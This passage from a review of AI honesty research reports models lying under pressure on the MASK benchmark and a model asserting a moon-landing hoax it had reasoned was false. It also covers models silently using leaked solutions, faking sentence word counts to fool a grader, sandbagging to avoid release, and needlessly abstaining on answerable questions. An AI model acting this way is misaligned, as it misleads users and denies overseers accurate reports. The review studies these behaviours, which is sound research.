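The third option also changes the question. In these logic problems, "unknown" normally means that the premises don't settle the matter, and it is the correct label for some problems in the collections the researchers drew from. When the only options are "true" and "false", one of them must follow from the premises. With three options, failing to find a proof either way is some evidence that none exists. This would explain why the models chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps, and why, when asked why they had abstained, they nearly always replied that the problem could not be answered. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, where this difficulty doesn't arise, models chose an added "Unknown" option in at most 7.4% of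 replies, and adding it lowered accuracy only slightly.

The reasoning the models wrote before choosing "Unknown" could give more direct evidence that they withheld answers. A separate classifier found the correct conclusion in that reasoning in 40.6% of these cases and a wrong one in 37.4%, so the reasoning favored the right answer only slightly. There is stronger evidence that the behaviour is stable. In repeated runs, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of the problems they had declined, far more than chance would produce.

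Instruction training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to contribute. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-trained versions chose "Unknown" more often than the pretrained ones. This difference mostly disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues suggest that smaller models learn to confuse unanswerable problems with difficult ones because the training examples use the same words to abstain from both.

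### Counting needless abstention

A test that counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't show how many abstentions were needless. It also has to establish what the model can answer, as Chern and colleagues did by repeated sampling. It can then report two rates:

needless abstention = known questions declined / all known questions

unfounded answers = unknown questions answered / all unknown questions

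Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100. It declines 12 of those 60, a needless abstention rate of 20%, and answers 10 of the other 40, an unfounded answer rate of 25%. An ordinary test would record 42 abstentions without showing that the model knew the answer in 12 of them. When questions have only two or three options, the test must also allow for lucky guesses, as the 66% figure shows.

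Lowering either the rate of wrong answers or the rate of withheld right answers usually raises the other. The increase is smaller when the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. The model simulated in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* had an AUROC of 0.71 and had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%, and the share would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95. The paper puts most published results for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, so a strict limit on wrong answers will cause models to withhold many right ones.

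The same paper recommends hedging to avoid this loss. If a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 60% in each of a group of answers, abstaining on all of them discards six right answers for every four wrong ones. Giving the answers with a suitable hedge keeps the right ones and warns the reader that some may be wrong. This is sensible when the reader can check an answer, but it depends on the hedges being informative, and the results on wording give little reason to think they are.

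Models can be needlessly cautious about judgements as well as facts. Michael and colleagues found that models tend to understate their confidence on easy tests. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, by FutureSearch, describes excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other agents on the company's forecasting benchmark. The company suggests that training against overconfidence could make models unwilling to state conclusions that the evidence justifies. FutureSearch calls these examples rare, so they don't show how common the problem is.

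### Clinging to an answer and giving it up

Chatbot users often notice that a model defends a wrong answer in one conversation and abandons a right one in the next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, designed an experiment to explain both behaviours. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of a set of cities. In a second turn, they told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%, and let it choose again. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".

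Gemma was much less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible. Over all conditions, it changed 13.1% of visible answers and 32.5% of hidden ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. When the adviser gave no answer and the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was 21 points higher than it should have been.

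A separate test showed that the model was not just copying its earlier answer. It had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, although it could do the task perfectly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a related bias, in which models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers attributed to the user. Presenting an answer as the user's made their confidence better calibrated.

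To judge how much Gemma should have changed its mind, Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule. If its confidence in the first answer is p and the adviser is right with probability a, then after a disagreement its confidence should be

new confidence = (1 − a) × p / [(1 − a) × p + a × (1 − p)]

On a question with two options, a model that is 80% confident in its answer should drop to 63% if an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, but it should keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. It should ignore an adviser who is right half the time, because that adviser's opinion gives no information.

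When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after a disagreement by about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the 80% example, a drop that large would take its confidence to about 37%, and Gemma would switch answers. It hardly overreacted to agreement, where the ratio was 1.1. The next table shows how confident Gemma had to be to keep its answer more than half the time.

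| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the clearest sign of a fault, because there Gemma changed its answers in response to advice that was worthless by its own description. Some of the switching may be due to the prompt, since reporting a disagreement and then inviting the model to change its answer may suggest that a change is expected.

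In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer is visible, and the two biases then work in opposite directions. When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its final confidence was on average 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. Even if the biases roughly cancel on average, a model can still keep its answer too readily in one conversation and give it up too readily in the next. GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview was also biased towards keeping visible answers, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. All these models are now old, and the leading ones may behave differently.

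### Deference and reasonable updating

A model that changes its answer after an objection may be updating on evidence or deferring to the person who objects. If it is updating on evidence, the change should depend on how informative the objection is, so a correct counterexample should affect its confidence a lot and "Are you sure?" hardly at all. Agreement from a reliable source should also raise its confidence about as readily as disagreement lowers it.

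By these standards, Gemma's updating was partly sound, because it switched answers more often when the adviser was more accurate. But it gave disagreement too much weight. The adviser was another model, so a tendency to please the user can't easily explain the result. Some of what looks like flattery in everyday chats may therefore be a general oversensitivity to contradiction, and training a model not to flatter might not remove it.

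In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and followed each answer with a user message meant to change it. They calculated calibration error separately for each turn, using the length-corrected probability of the answer as the model's confidence. From the first turn to the second, the error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions. On trivia, it rose from 6% to 26%. The model became overconfident, so its confidence in the new answer was often as high as its confidence in the one it had given up.

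Far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Part of that difference arises when a model starts with more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then changes a fifth of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. It will lose 14 right answers and correct at most 6 wrong ones, because some wrong answers may be replaced with other wrong answers. Comparing the share of right answers lost with the share of wrong answers corrected would better test whether the model can tell good objections from bad ones.

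Some of the information a model needs to resist bad objections seems to be available in its hidden states. Zhang and colleagues trained a small probe on these states to estimate, at each turn, how likely the current answer was to be right. On trivia, the probe's calibration error in the second turn was 2%. They used the estimates to choose between words favored by the first turn and words favored by the current one, and report that this made answers more accurate under persuasion. Like other probes, this one may be less well calibrated on kinds of conversation it wasn't trained on.

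When a model abandons an answer under pressure, it may still hold that answer to be true while stating the new one. Calibration error can't show whether this is so, because it compares confidence with the facts, not with what the model would say if nobody had objected. Asking the question again in a new conversation would show whether the model still normally gives its original answer, but not what it held during the argument.

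### What readers make of the wording

Every score for decisiveness depends on an uncertain estimate of how people read a phrase. Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with the probabilities that people in a survey gave for phrases such as "highly likely", and found a correlation of 0.67. The scoring method from the 2024 study reached only 0.21 on the same comparison, although it had agreed well with people in its own check. Gani and colleagues later reached 0.88 with a newer model as the judge. The older scores are therefore less reliable than they look, at least for replies that contain hedges.

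How people read a phrase such as "probably" also depends heavily on the setting. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) links this problem to linguistic research on hedging. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that hedges make a statement more or less "fuzzy" where a plain true or false would not fit. A doctor's "probably" may call for a different reaction than a friend's, and a chatbot gives the reader few of the cues that help tell such uses apart.

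Hedges can nonetheless help. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that people are less likely to rely too heavily on a model when it expresses uncertainty in ordinary language. In Liu and colleagues' test, people preferred, 83% of the time, replies written under the MetaFaith prompts to replies written under a simple request to hedge. The test compared two ways of hedging, so it doesn't show that people prefer hedged replies to unhedged ones.

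*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* considers the objection that users like decisive answers, and that this preference is partly why training on human preferences makes models decisive. It replies that a model can hedge only the doubtful date or line of code and state the rest plainly. This would also protect correct answers, because a general warning at the end of a reply gives the reader as much reason to doubt what the model knows as what it guessed.

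## Statements that contradict what the model itself holds to be true

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model will sometimes write that the moon landing was faked when the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation) steers it towards that claim. It does this even though the reasoning it writes beforehand identifies the claim as false.

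Researchers need to know what a model answers when it isn't under pressure to give a particular answer, so that they can tell such a statement from a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a large test that compares the model's statements with those answers. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is mistaken but honest.

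### How the test works

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

1. **Pressure.** A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition.
2. **Belief.** Separately, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two questions about related details.
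3. **Judging.** Another language model maps each reply to a position on the proposition. "All scientific evidence indicates" introduces a clear position, while "some people say" does not.
4. **Comparison.** A program compares the positions. If the statement differs from the belief, the model lied. If the belief differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

Suppose a prompt casts the model as a press officer who has to comment on poverty in 2020. Four combinations are possible:

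| Answer to the neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

Accuracy depends on whether the model's belief is true, so the second row counts as accurate even though the model tells the public something false. In the last row, the model's statement is true but counts as a lie by this definition, because it contradicts the model's belief. This case should be rare, since the prompts push the model towards false statements.

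The researchers don't count it as a lie when a model avoids taking a position under pressure, or when it answers the neutral questions inconsistently, which they record as "no belief". The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies.

The pressure comes in six kinds:

- **Known facts.** The situation gives the model a reason to deny something widely documented.
- **Facts in the prompt.** The system prompt privately supplies certain facts and encourages the model to tell the user a different story.
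- **Doubling down.** The model has already stated a falsehood and has to stand by it or withdraw it.
- **Fabricated statistics.** The task tempts the model to invent or alter numbers.
- **Continuations.** The model receives a draft that contains falsehoods, with a request to carry on writing.
- **Disinformation.** Someone asks the model to produce misinformation.

Ren and colleagues dropped or reworked prompts that did not produce a deceptive reply. Their results therefore show how models behave under pressure selected to produce deception, and do not measure how often models lie in ordinary use.

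### Larger models were more accurate but not more honest

The table gives results for five of the models. The fourth and fifth columns were calculated from the published figures, and the fifth leaves out evasive replies and cases with no belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of clear cases | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
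| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got the best official honesty score in the study because it seldom both held a consistent belief and took a clear position. When it did both, it lied about half the time. A model can score well on this measure by knowing little, just as it can get a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

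The study's best-known finding is that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The fall in honesty was weaker when the researchers left out examples on which a model had no belief, and it disappeared under a stricter rule that runs each prompt ten times and counts a single lie as failure. The larger models of that period were clearly more accurate and no more honest, but whether they were *less* honest depends on how honesty is scored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model tested and lied less than most models of similar ability, so greater knowledge doesn't have to mean less honesty.

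An independent researcher has since run the test on seven newer models. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of the results, accuracy still rises with computation, and most of the new models are about as honest as the earlier downward trend predicts, or less so. Two models, which the preview does not name, are far more honest than the trend predicts and are also among the most accurate.

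### Scores for 2026 models

Developers now run MASK themselves. The figures below for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 come from *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card. Those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that transcribes charts from an earlier card. The figures for Grok 4 and 4.20 come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and those for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 come from its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

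| Model | Lied under pressure | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | Public prompts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.6% | Public prompts |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9% | Public prompts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | Public prompts |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 15% | Public prompts |
| Grok 4 | 43% | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | Obvious role play not counted |
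| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | Obvious role play not counted |

These rates are mostly well below those of 2025, but newer models don't always do better. Anthropic used 904 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about two points, so the rise from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic attributes the rise to the newer model's willingness to follow system prompts that ask for claims the model judges "low-harm", such as that aliens built the pyramids. In the company's automated audit of simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than its predecessors. It less often claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't, and it flattered users less.

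xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may lie less than Grok 4 because it follows instructions better. This explanation is hard to accept without more detail. MASK often puts the pressure in the system prompt, and for Mythos 5.1, obeying the system prompt was what produced the lies. xAI also blames better instruction-following for Grok 4.20's greater willingness to help when a system prompt encourages misuse.

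xAI released *Grok Code Fast 1*, a model for programming, even though its dishonesty rate was 71.9% and the company's own risk framework set a limit of 50%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post. xAI said it wasn't concerned because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

### Role play

A model that says something false because it is following a system prompt may be playing a role rather than lying, like an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark." The last two rows of the table suggest that either the newer Grok models lie far less than Grok 4.20, or much of what the ordinary test counts as lying is role play. xAI doesn't give both scores for any one model, so outsiders can't tell which.

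Ren and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out fictional and silly scenarios. Their prompts ask for things like press statements and grant proposals, which someone could use to deceive real people. But they assume the intent to deceive from the scenario and don't check whether the model has it. A request for a moon-hoax article shows why this is difficult. The person who asked for the article knows it was written to order, but someone who later finds it online may not. The model would then have helped to deceive that reader without deceiving its user. This is a fault, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would give a false answer to someone who sincerely asked about the moon landing.

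### What three consistent answers show

Asking three times is a good way to rule out guessing. If a model has no stored birthday for someone, it will usually give different dates, and MASK will record no belief. Consistent answers show that the model reliably answers neutral questions in the same way, which is all that Ren and colleagues mean by belief. This consistency doesn't show that the model relied on the same information when it replied under pressure.

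A model can also change its answer without lying. In Simhi and colleagues' follow-up study, harmless prompt changes made small models miss 4% to 5% of the trivia questions they knew. That is far below GPT-4o's lie rate of 44.5% but about the same as Claude Opus 5's 5%. Large models probably make such mistakes less often on the well-known facts in MASK. But MASK has no control prompt that changes the setting without adding pressure, so it can't show how many of the remaining lies are mistakes of this kind.

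The automatic judge adds further uncertainty. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples they labelled by hand. The disagreement hardly matters when comparing 63% with 27%, but it does when comparing 5% with 9%.

A model's written reasoning can be better evidence of what it believes than its answers to repeated questions. Mythos 5.1 identified the moon-landing claim as false and then asserted it in the same reply, so neither a slip nor a change of belief explains the result. For 274 of the public examples, the neutral questions are unnecessary because the prompt supplies the facts and the model is assumed to accept them.

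### Evasion and omission

Whether evasion counts as honest affects how well remedies seem to work. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) added an "honest" direction to the hidden states of seven small models. The honesty score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. This score seems to measure the share of openly honest replies, since the starting figure is close to the 18.8% that Ren and colleagues classed as openly honest for this model and far from the 76.5% that were not lies. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model answering questions it used to dodge, which is an improvement but not necessarily a reduction in lying.

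MASK also doesn't measure lies of omission, in which a model misleads someone by leaving something out. Anthropic tests one form of this by giving models programming tasks whose solution has leaked into the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. Claude Opus 5, which had a much better MASK score, did so even more often. A model that rarely contradicts its beliefs can still mislead users about how it did the work.

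### Asking models to report what they did

A model that can recognise its own false statements might admit to them once the reason for making them is gone. Ren and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o by taking it out of its assigned role after each reply under pressure and asking whether it had been truthful. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with MASK's classification 83.6% of the time. MASK classified about 67% of these replies as lies, so always admitting to lying would have given about 67% agreement. GPT-4o's clearly higher agreement is evidence that MASK detects something the model can also identify.

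OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

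In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it wrote that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words and that it had not met the requirement.

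In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model that fools the grader of its answers might not fool the grader of its confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then gets more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one can cite the exact line that cheats, which is easy to verify. If honest confessions convince the judge more than half the time, they get more reward than false ones. The word-count experiment supports this. OpenAI used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

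Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions without confessing at an average rate of 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a later round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. After misbehaving, the trained model more often admitted that this had made it fail an objective, whereas before training it had often been unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model has a reason to do badly on purpose because a score above 50% would prevent its release. The model admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't say why. Barak and colleagues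 call most of these cases borderline, but leaving out the motive is a substantial gap because the motive separates a deliberate wrong answer from a mistake.

Most failures to confess occurred when the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions may therefore reveal lies and shortcuts, but they are unlikely to reveal a fact the model invented without realising it. They also don't prevent misbehaviour, and a model may not mention a kind of fault that nobody asked about. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

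### Whether "dishonest" is the right word

Anthropic defines honesty broadly. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, it counts a model as honest if it is truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and "free of epistemic cowardice", and it discusses hallucinations under the same heading. The best argument for including hallucinations is that a flat assertion implies the speaker has grounds for it. Someone who invents an expansion of the acronym PGGB and states it as fact misrepresents what they know, even if they don't know the expansion is wrong.

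If this description is right, models should often contain signs of doubt that their answers don't express. Cacioli's probe found such signs in one small model, but that doesn't prove the model was hiding its doubts. When a model contains no such signs, calling its error dishonest adds little.

Ren and colleagues want to call a model dishonest only when it contradicts its own beliefs. They object that broader tests partly measure knowledge, so a model can seem more honest merely because it has learned more facts. In their view, accuracy and honesty should be able to change independently, and the evidence supports this. Mythos 5.1 had a better net score than Opus 5 on factual questions but lied roughly three times as often under pressure. Honesty and calibration can also improve together. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, the lie rate fell from 43% to 27%, and calibration error on a set of expert questions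 fell from 0.58 to 0.19.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) also ties honesty to belief, but its rule is stricter than MASK's because it requires a system to believe whatever it states. A model that picks a birthday at random breaks this rule because it doesn't believe the date. Under MASK, the same answer isn't a lie because the model has no belief for it to contradict. The two definitions therefore classify the most common kind of hallucination differently.

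In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot produces convincing text without any concern for truth, so even its correct answers are bullshit. They borrow the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. If they are right, a model's claims should depend little on its beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this as one minus the strength of the correlation between the two. A consistent truth-teller and a consistent liar both score 0, and a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1. The researchers found that training on human feedback raised models' scores.

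The evidence is against describing everything a chatbot writes as indifferent to the truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about names it doesn't recognise, and the leading models in MASK gave consistent, correct answers to most of the neutral questions. Mythos 5.1 worked out that the moon-landing claim was false before making it, which is closer to lying in Frankfurt's sense, if the article counts as a sincere assertion at all. The "(12)" in the chef's letter is a better example of bullshit, because the model had not worked out how many words the sentence contained and had the same reason to write "(12)" whether or not the number was right.
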